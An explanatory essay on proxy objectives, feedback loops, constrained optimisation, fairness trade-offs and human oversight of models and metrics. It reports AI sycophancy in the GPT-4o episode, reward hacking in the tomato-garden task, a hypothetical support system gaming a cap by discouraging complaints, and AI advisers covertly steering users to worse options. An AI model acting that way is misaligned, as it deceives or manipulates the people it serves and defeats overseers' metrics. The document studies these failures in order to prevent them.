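In words, retraining on the data that the model itself produced gives the same model back.

Suppose a model predicts what share of a user's clicks will go to angry posts, and the feed promotes such posts in proportion to the prediction. Suppose also that the actual share is 10% plus half of the prediction. If the first prediction is 10%, the actual share is 15%. Repeated retraining then raises the share to 17.5%, 18.75% and eventually close to 20%. At 20%, the prediction matches the actual share, so retraining no longer changes it. The model would then pass a test of accuracy, even though the share would have been 10% without any promotion.

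According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining is certain to settle like this if the loss is suitably smooth and curved and

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss function curves, and β measures how fast its slope can change. In the example, ε is 0.5, below the limit of 1. If each extra point of predicted anger raised the true share by more than one point, every round of retraining would push that share higher.

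*Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that stable models sometimes come close to the best possible result, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst.

A hypothetical music service promotes jazz at a level θ between 0 and 1. Listeners' interest in jazz settles at 0.8θ, and the service gains θ × interest − θ²/2, where θ²/2 is the loss from showing less of other music. Full promotion leads to an interest of 0.8 and a gain of 0.3. But retraining treats that interest as fixed, and the best level for a fixed interest of 0.8 is θ = 0.8. Interest then falls to 0.64, the next model promotes jazz at 0.64, and the cycle continues until jazz disappears and the gain is zero. Any steady level of promotion above zero would have done better. To find this out, the service would have to deliberately try several levels and wait for listeners to respond.

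Language models trained on earlier models' answers can go through a similar loop, as happened with OpenAI's goblins. The evidence for such loops on social media is suggestive. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter. The values expressed by the accounts they followed matched their own fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the values amplified by the ranking had a correlation of −0.15 with their own.

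Replies may be part of the reason. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and people often reply to argue. Likes and reposts matched users' stated values, while replies matched them barely or not at all. If the ranking counts an argumentative reply as interest, the user will see more posts to argue with. But the data on users' own engagement covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues did not test whether replies caused the mismatch. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalisation combined with rewards for engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content.

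### Whether the ranking changes what people think

A ranking that briefly makes people angry may not change their attitudes. Most experiments on this question measure *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Participants usually rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms. Cunningham and colleagues put the fall at 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. On Facebook, users saw about half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Polarisation did not detectably change.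 *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes two companion experiments, one that removed reshared posts and another that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither measurably changed polarisation.

These results are good evidence that switching to a chronological feed for three months does little to reduce polarisation. They are weaker evidence that the ranking never had an effect, because participants had already used the ranked feed for years and their friends still did. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, which altered the feed the researchers used for comparison.

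A later experiment on X suggests why turning a ranking off can fail to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to the chronological or the engagement-ranked feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after leaving it. Affective polarisation didn't change significantly in either direction, so a study that measured only polarisation would have missed the shift in political views.

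Experiments that target particular content have had more effect on polarisation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed at least four of eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic attitude. The extension moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Compared with control groups, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The 95% confidence interval for the first result ran from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. Engagement did not measurably change.

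*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, the new rankings narrowed the thermometer gap, a measure of polarisation, by 1.5 points. Daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit but rose by 19 on X, which suggests that X's own ranking was not maximising the time people spent there. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with two rankings that inserted news or posts challenging political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant fall in reported experience.

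The researchers had planned to examine ten outcomes, and the effect on polarisation only just passed the usual 5% threshold. With ten independent tests and no real effects, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The similar result in the one-week experiment makes a fluke less likely, but both effects are only one or two points on a 100-point scale. Reranking would need a much larger effect to undo the growth in American polarisation, which Stray and colleagues put at about 0.6 points a year over four decades.

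The disagreement between these studies is smaller than it looks, because they measured different things.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | What people do when they see a post | Whether they are glad they did it |
| Asking whether someone wants more posts like this one | Considered preference about content | Harm to other people, such as hostility that the reader enjoys |
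| Feelings straight after a post | Immediate reactions | Whether they last; in the one-week experiment, changes in anger did not show up in the survey afterwards |
| Feeling thermometer weeks later | General attitudes to the parties | Changes in views on particular issues |
| Long-term use | Whether people keep coming back | How much good the visits do them |

All of the experiments also share the limitation of Facebook's holdout group, because publishers and politicians went on writing for everyone else's feed.

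### Asking people and waiting longer

The most direct response to impulsive clicks is to ask people what they think of a post. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already doing this. A platform asks a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict the answers, and adds the predictions to the ranking formula. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, applying this method to political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

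The predictions are rough, with one platform reporting a typical correlation of 0.2 with people's actual answers, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. Answers also depend on the wording, since people respond differently to "Does this post make you angry?" than to a question about whether it would anger others. Predicted answers are also another proxy that publishers may learn to satisfy. But random sampling makes the survey itself harder to manipulate than likes or complaints, which an organised group can produce in large numbers.

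Buttons such as "show me less of this" also collect considered preferences, but few people use them. When Meta let users hide like counts, 0.72% did so, compared with 35% who left them hidden when that was the default. Even rare signals can be useful for training, though. Facebook used clicks on the "X" beside posts to predict what other people would dislike. Adding these predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

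Platforms usually test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, which can be too short to show even whether it helps or hurts a metric. Facebook once removed several quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month their activity was up by about 0.4% on one measure, but after two years it was lower than other users'. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the holdout group.

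A team can guard against this by keeping a holdout group for six to twelve months and comparing how often its members come back with how often other users do. The group needs to be large if the team also wants to measure attitudes. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 survey answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 17,400 for an effect of 0.03. To see how publishers adapt, the team would have to change the ranking for a whole country or community and track what people there post.

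Long-term use is a better proxy than clicks, but it doesn't show how much users value each visit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user comes back whenever a visit is worth more than nothing, so the platform can't distinguish a session worth 1 from a session worth 19. Long-term use therefore works better alongside survey answers than in place of them, perhaps with one of the two as a guardrail metric that must not get worse.

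Averages can also hide harm to a few people. A 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them, and a diet video that is harmless to see once may harm someone with an eating disorder who sees dozens. In the one-week experiment on X, the extension moved an average of 85 hostile posts per user down the feed each day, but the median was only 22, so a minority of users had been getting most of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommendations that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, instead of reducing the average. A data scientist can likewise track how much of a given type of content the most exposed users see, and limit how often the system shows it to any one person.

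## Writing an objective that includes more of what matters

Adding survey answers to a feed's ranking formula is one example of a broader remedy, which is to write more of the goal into the objective. A team can do this in four steps:

1. List what would make a high score unacceptable. It helps to imagine that the closure rate has reached 99% and the head of support wants to switch the system off, then ask engineers, managers and customers why.
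2. Find a measure for each item. Every measure is a new proxy, so it needs the same validity checks as a label. Items without a measure stay on the list, because somebody can still check them by reading tickets.
3. Decide whether each measure should be a *weighted term*, which training trades off against the rest, a *hard constraint*, which the system has to satisfy, or a guardrail metric, which must not get worse when another measure improves.
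4. Set the weights and limits before comparing systems, and write down who chose them.

For the support desk, the result might look like this:

| What would make a high closure rate unacceptable | Measure | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets close with the problem unsolved | Tickets that customers reopen within 14 days | Hard constraint |
| Customers who write in halting English get worse service | Gap in reopened tickets between them and other customers | Hard constraint |
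| Engineers spend their time on easy tickets | Engineer hours per ticket | Weighted term |
| Customers leave | Contracts cancelled within six months | Guardrail metric |
| Replies are curt | None yet | A manager reads 50 replies a week |

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, recommend giving preferences weights and treating requirements as constraints. The company would use more engineer hours if they solved enough extra problems, so hours get a weight. Cancellations appear too late to use in training, but a long experiment can track them.

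### Weights, limits and prices

One formula covers both weights and constraints. Training minimises

L(θ) + λ(g(θ) − c)

where θ stands for the model's settings, L is the loss, g is the quantity to keep down, c is its limit, and λ is a number that can't be negative. It acts as a price, because each extra unit of g adds λ to the total.

If the data scientist fixes λ in advance, g is a weighted term, and the limit c makes no difference because it changes every model's total by the same amount. If λ instead rises during training when g is above c and falls when g is below c, g is a constraint.

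Suppose the desk is choosing between three systems, and assume for now that it can count wrong closures accurately. L is minus the number of tickets closed, so the best system is the one with the highest value of closures − λ × wrong closures.

| System | Closed per 1,000 | Wrongly closed | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 120 | 840 | 780 | 540 |
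| B | 860 | 50 | 835 | 810 | 710 |
| C | 800 | 20 | 790 | 780 | 740 |

Moving from B to A raises total closures by 40 and wrong closures by 70, so A scores highest only if λ is below 40/70, or about 0.57. Moving from C to B raises total closures by 60 and wrong closures by 30, so C scores highest if λ is above 2. B scores highest in between. A penalty can also be too small to stop the objective from rewarding wrong closures. At λ = 0.5, each wrong closure still adds half a point overall, because it earns one point as a closure and loses only half a point for being wrong.

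With a constraint, the head of support only has to say how many wrong closures she could accept, not how much each one should count. A cap of 60 per 1,000 selects B, and a cap of 30 selects C.

A system can be the best choice under a cap but not under any fixed weight. Suppose system D closes 820 tickets, 35 of them wrongly. B beats it whenever λ is below 2.67, and C beats it whenever λ is above 1.33, so D is never the best at any λ. But if the desk has to pick one system and the cap is 40 wrong closures, D is the best choice. Ramirez and colleagues prove that this can also happen in continuous problems, where every fixed weight leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or stays further within it than necessary and performs worse as a result.

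The manager can also use the exchange rate between total closures and wrong closures to judge whether a cap is too low. Suppose the desk could split its tickets between B and C. A cap of 30 wrong closures would let it send a third of its tickets to B and close 820 in total, while a cap of 31 would allow 822. The exchange rate at this cap is therefore two closures per wrong closure, and if the manager would gladly accept that, the cap is too low.

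### How training finds the price

A common method starts with λ at zero and repeatedly applies

new λ = max(0, old λ + η(g − c))

where η sets the size of each step. With a cap of 60 and η = 0.01, A wins at first and is 60 over the cap, so λ rises to 0.6. B then wins and is 10 under the cap, so λ falls to 0.5 and A wins again. The price keeps moving back and forth because the desk has only a few systems to choose from. A model that can change gradually is more likely to settle, but Ramirez and colleagues warn that λ can oscillate there too, and that damping it adds more settings to tune.

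Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adjustable λ, 15 came within a percentage point of the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a fixed weight that worked, but point out that the same 20 values included many workable step sizes and no workable weight. Searching for a weight also takes a lot of computation, because each attempt needs a full training run. In an earlier experiment, which required half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding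 a good weight took seven runs, while a constrained method needed one.

They also argue that a stated limit makes people more accountable. Raising a cap from 30 to 60 is a visible decision. Lowering a weight from 3 to 1 has the same effect here but can look like routine tuning.

A constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data, so the team has to check it again on new tickets. A trade-off set with weights may also change on new data. Sometimes no model can satisfy all the constraints, and a λ that keeps growing is often a sign of this.

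### Guardrails in experiments

Guardrail metrics are most common in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version of a product. The team picks a success metric that the new version should improve and several guardrails that it should not worsen. Schultzberg's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* reports that guardrails lead Spotify to roll back 42% of its experiments.

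Spotify's reference page *guardrail metric* presents this figure as evidence that the company catches real harm before launch. Some of that harm is probably real, but the figure alone can't show how much. As with the ten outcomes in Stray and colleagues' study, ten independent guardrails tested at the 5% threshold would raise at least one false alarm in 40% of harmless experiments. Adding guardrails therefore leads to more false alarms unless the team makes each test stricter, which makes real harm harder to detect.

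A guardrail also needs a margin, the largest harm that the team would tolerate. Suppose 5% of customers reopen their tickets under the old system and 6% under the new one, with about 6,000 tickets in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. If the margin is 2 points, the new system passes, because the data rule out a larger increase. But the data also show that the new system increased the reopening rate. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends running both tests, one for harm beyond the margin and one for any harm at all, in case the margin is too generous.

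A failed guardrail can prompt a discussion instead of automatically blocking a change. Mixpanel's *Guardrail metrics* quotes Airbnb's example of hiding house rules at checkout, which might increase bookings but lower guests' ratings. Airbnb requires a discussion before an experiment that harms a protected metric can proceed.

### Fairness conditions that can't all hold

A longer objective can't include everything people value if some of those values conflict. The clearest example comes from models that flag people as high risk. Four quantities describe such a model's results for a group:

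- the *base rate* p, the share of people who have the outcome
- *precision*, the share of flagged people who have it
- the *miss rate*, the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag
- the *false positive rate*, the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags

It seems fair to ask for the last three to be the same in every group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that this is generally impossible when base rates differ, because

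false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

The formula comes from counting people. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 members, and the model has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged (a fifth of all flags) | 100 | 40 |
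| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Somebody who will never have the outcome is four times as likely to be falsely flagged if they are in the first group. Nobody made an error in building the model, and more data would not help unless it made the predictions perfect. To equalise the false positive rates, the designer has to let either precision or the miss rate differ between the groups.

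Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that the tool's precision was about the same for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. Under the formula, if precision and miss rates were equal, the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. These reoffending rates may be wrong, because a record of reoffending depends partly on whom the police arrest.

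Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Their three conditions are that a score of, say, 30% should mean a 30% chance of the outcome in every group, that the average score of people with the outcome should be the same in every group, and that the average score of people without it should also be the same in every group.

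If y is the average score of people with the outcome and x that of people without it, the first condition makes the average score in each group equal its base rate:

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

x must equal 1 − y when the base rate is 50%, and (1 − y)/4 when it is 20%. Both can be true only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can't all hold even approximately unless the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The result also applies to scores that people assign by judgement, so replacing the model with a committee would not avoid the conflict.

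### Who decides, and how to ask the people affected

Mathematics can't determine which condition to relax. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way to settle the conflict. A data scientist can work out the available options, who each would affect, and how. The choice should belong to somebody with the authority to make it and the responsibility to answer for it, such as a hospital's board or, for sentencing, a legislature. Where the law already sets a requirement, nobody in the company may trade it away.

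The dispute at the support desk is over the value of λ. The finance director might say that a wrong closure costs the company half as much as a timely one saves, so λ is 0.5 and the objective selects A. Customers might say that a wrong closure is as bad as waiting three extra days. If a timely closure saves them one day, λ is 3 and the objective selects C.

The team can ask a random sample of customers what they think, since volunteers may be unusually angry or loyal. People will find counts easier to judge than error rates or formulas. For example, the team could ask customers to choose between a desk that closes 860 tickets in a day and gets 50 of them wrong, and one that closes 800 and gets 20 wrong. For a model that flags people, the sample should include those it could wrongly flag and those who would suffer if it missed someone. The best times to ask are before anyone builds the model,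 when the target is still easy to change, and again after people have experienced the results. The team should also publish its decision and its reasons for overruling any objections.

The average answer can mislead. An average of three days could come from 90% of customers who say one day and 10% who say 21, perhaps because a fault stops their whole business. The desk could then use B for the 90% and C for the 10%, which would suit both groups better than using C for everyone.

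### Treating the written objective as evidence

Even people who choose an objective carefully write it with particular situations in mind, so some researchers have the system treat the written objective as evidence of what its designer wants rather than as the final definition.

An early version of this idea came from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the training environment:

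P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the resulting behaviour would score on the true reward in the training environment, and β measures how skilled the designer is. The system uses this to infer which true rewards the designer might have had in mind.

In their test, a designer rewards a simulated robot for reaching a target while keeping off the grass. The training map has only dirt and grass, but the real one also has lava, which the designer never thought about. Suppose a lava square could be worth −10, 0 or +10, and crossing it saves four steps that are worth −1 each. Since the training map had no lava, all three values fit the written reward equally well. Counting the saved steps, crossing is worth +4 on average, so a robot that maximised the average reward would cross. A robot that maximised the worst-case reward would go around, because crossing could be worth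 −6.

The robot in the experiment planned for the worst case and reliably avoided lava in the simple versions of the task. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had never seen lava and sometimes mistook it for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a robot would also avoid pleasant surprises, like a pot of gold. The method works well only if the rewards it considers include something close to the true one. It also has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, which is slow in complex settings.

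The same reasoning applies to the support desk. In the old tickets, customers with a live fault rarely got the closing warning, so a high closure rate in those tickets is no evidence that the head of support would accept sending the warning to customers whose fault is still live.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Another approach is to correct the written reward wherever it turns out to be wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that adds a learned correction to the reward in repeated rounds. Each round trains an agent on the current reward. People then say whether they prefer the agent's behaviour or that of a reference policy, such as current practice, and the method updates the correction to fit their answers.

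Many corrections to the written reward would fit the same human preferences. In one task, an agent should water every tomato in a garden, but the written reward counts tomatoes that *look* watered, so the agent stays at the sprinkler, where they all do. People prefer the reference policy, which waters only a few tomatoes. Ordinary preference learning tends to raise the reward for those few tomatoes, so the next agent waters them and ignores the rest. The repair method is biased towards lowering the reward for standing at the sprinkler and leaving everything else unchanged, so the next agent is still rewarded for watering the other tomatoes.

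The researchers tested this method on the tomato garden and on the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues used. It matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four environments within the available number of comparisons. After two rounds, it was well ahead in every environment except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well.

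The preferences in these experiments came from the true reward, with some random errors, rather than from people. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 preferences, which the researchers say would be too expensive to collect from experts. In the diabetes simulator, training on the repaired reward for longer than in the repair rounds eventually made results worse, so training on a repaired reward still needs early stopping. The method can also stall once the agent does better than the reference policy, because people's answers then agree with the reward and no longer help correct it.

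### Training for every goal that fits the proxy

Inverse reward design uses the situation in which somebody wrote the objective. Liu and colleagues, who train an agent against the worst goal that fits the proxy, use only the correlation r between the proxy and the goal under a base policy. If P is the gain in the proxy in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the agent has moved from the base policy's usual situations, the guaranteed gain in the goal is

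rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

With r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and P = 0.8, this is 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. With P = 1, it is 0.8, compared with 0.5 from their formula.

The method optimises the worst case, so its better worst-case results are unsurprising. Its results on the actual goal were mixed. In the table, higher scores are better, and the diabetes scores are in thousands. "Improved penalty" is Laidlaw and colleagues' method with a more thoroughly trained network for estimating how unusual a situation is.

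| Task | Base policy | Original penalty | Improved penalty | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| Diabetes | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | not tested | 16.32 |

Worst-case training beat the base policy on all five tasks, but the original penalty beat worst-case training on three of them. In the pandemic and diabetes simulators, worst-case training's advantage over the original penalty seems to come mostly from the better-trained network, since the improved penalty did almost as well.

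The method also depends heavily on the assumed value of r. In the tomato garden, values from 0.2 to 0.6 gave scores between 6.7 and 8.2. Every other value that Liu and colleagues tried gave about 1 or less, far below the base policy's score. They suggest starting with a moderate r of around 0.3 or 0.4 when the true value is unknown. But their selection procedure chose 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for diabetes, so a team would do better to estimate r from human judgements, as it would for Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

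### The objection that something is always missing

A sceptic could object that a longer objective still leaves things out, and that a system can game every measure on the list. The first objection is correct. Anything the list omits can still fall to its minimum if it competes for resources with what the list includes, and nobody has a reliable way to complete the list. Liu and colleagues call the choice of features a fundamental and unresolved challenge. In their example, the diabetes simulator, someone without medical training could not tell which of the many health indicators matter.

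They also tested the method with an incomplete list of features. One version assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known features, and its worst-case performance fell when they evaluated it on features missing from its training. The performance of the general version, which makes no such assumption, changed little. An incomplete list can therefore make results worse if the method treats it as complete.

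The second point depends on whether the system can influence what a measure misses. Suppose only 70% of customers with a wrongly closed ticket reopen it, whichever system closed it. The desk would then undercount wrong closures by the same proportion for every system. It would count 84 for A, 35 for B and 14 for C, and a cap of 60 would still select B.

Suppose a new system, E, closes 900 tickets, 120 of them wrongly, just as A does, but words its messages so that customers don't realise they can reopen a ticket, and only 40 customers reopen one. E stays within the cap and beats B, although it leaves more than twice as many customers with unsolved problems as B does. The constraint has made the desk reward a system for discouraging complaints.

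The desk could catch this by phoning a random sample of customers whose tickets it closed and asking whether the problem is solved. In 200 calls, it would expect to find about 27 unsolved problems under E and 12 under B. If the system never trains on these answers, it has less chance to learn to influence them, so they are more useful as a guardrail than as another term in the objective.

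## Human oversight of models and metrics

*Human oversight* means that people check a model's objective, behaviour or decisions and have the authority to change or stop the model. For example, phoning a sample of customers protects customers only if somebody compares the answers with the closure rate and can change the system. People can oversee a model before training, during training and launch, or while it is in use, and they need different information at each stage.

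| Stage | What the overseer must see | What they must judge | What they must be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | How staff recorded the label, some real records, and a list of what the objective leaves out | Whether a very high score would satisfy the people who want the system | The project, or the choice of target |
| Training and launch | Fresh human ratings beside the proxy, the highest-scoring outputs, results by group, testers' notes | Whether the gain in the score is a gain in the goal | The training run or the release |
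| In use | The case itself, facts the model lacks, and how earlier decisions turned out | Whether this is a case the model gets wrong | A single decision, and the whole system if errors mount up |

The last row is what people usually mean by "a human in the loop", but checking single decisions is a poor way to find a bad proxy. A ticket a customer abandoned looks much like one an engineer solved. Doctors reviewed the patients the care-management algorithm picked out, but researchers found its bias only by comparing thousands of records. Review before training can also miss a bad proxy because reviewers have to anticipate the problem, and nobody would have thought to ask whether a reward for playfulness would produce goblins.

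When an AI agent does the analysis, the overseer also has to see how the agent did it. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, says that someone who delegates data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. The agent's explanation is not enough, since language models sometimes describe a flaw in their code without fixing it.

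### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this habit of pleasing the user *sycophancy*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

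OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

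Each of these changes had looked beneficial alone. To see how that can happen, suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user feedback gives them 5 and 9. If feedback has weight *w*, the honest reply scores 8 + 5*w* and the flattering one 6 + 9*w*, so the flattering reply scores higher once *w* passes 0.5. Starting from zero, three changes that each add 0.2 to the weight would pass if tested separately, but together they would raise it to 0.6 and put the flattering reply ahead.

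The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Its scores on fixed sets of test questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talk to each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", and some of them said this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but no launch test measured sycophancy.

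OpenAI relied on good numbers despite a vague unease about the model. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for model behaviour already had a section on avoiding sycophancy. But nobody had turned that section into a test that could stop a launch.

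OpenAI has since changed its launch rules. Deception, unreliability or a bad personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test results are good. The company also added tests for sycophancy and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

### When judgement should overrule a good metric

A good score can't resolve a concern about something the score doesn't measure. OpenAI's A/B tests had no detailed measure of sycophancy, so the model could be expected to do well whether or not it was sycophantic. The tests were also not independent of the training, because OpenAI judged them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to do well on those same ratings.

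How much weight the testers' unease deserved depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report that. Suppose 20 of every 200 updates have a serious fault that the metrics miss, and testers feel uneasy about 12 of those 20 and 27 of the 180 sound ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a 12 in 39 chance, or 31%, of having a serious fault. Holding it back is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about three times as bad as the delay. If testers were uneasy about half of all sound updates, the chance would fall to 12% and the harm would have to be more than eight times as bad as the delay.

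A team can estimate these numbers by recording what testers say before each launch and what happens afterwards. It can also delay an update to investigate testers' concerns. OpenAI's testers could have spent another few days finding out what felt wrong, and a simple test, such as asking the model to assess several terrible business plans, might have shown it.

Judgement deserves less weight when the metric directly measures what is in dispute. For example, if a manager feels that a new system leaves more problems unsolved, but a phone survey of randomly chosen customers finds fewer, the team should usually believe the customers.

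### Why reviewers miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some ban fully automated decisions, some require that staff be able to overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make matters worse by making faulty algorithms appear safe. An agency can buy a poor tool, assign an official to oversee it, and blame that official when the tool fails.

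Reviewers can trust a model too little as well as too much. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists used CheXpert, a system that reads chest X-rays. They often overruled the system when its confidence was high, and often deferred to it when its confidence was low and their own judgement was better. The tool gave them little basis for telling when to trust it.

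Skill may not protect reviewers from being misled. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection, though six people are too few for a firm conclusion. In another study it cites, estate agents valuing houses relied on manipulated asking prices as heavily as students did, but largely denied doing so, while the students admitted it.

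People who receive bad advice may not notice it. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made financial or personal decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. They raised the odds that participants would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times, yet 76% to 87% of participants still called them helpful. A satisfaction survey or thumbs-up button would have missed most of this harm.

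### Experts who adopted their AI agent's preferences

In all of these experiments, some answers were better than others. But much of a data scientist's work involves choices where competent people disagree, such as which outcome to measure. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts still make those choices themselves. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested that assumption in a randomised trial.

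*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes a study in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an intervention changed, evaluated an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each participant analysed the data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. The paper lists the five decisions participants had to make.

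| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison | Compare farms' levels, adjusting for their differences | Compare how farms changed over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Expand it |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. Its instructions were to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants did not know about these instructions.

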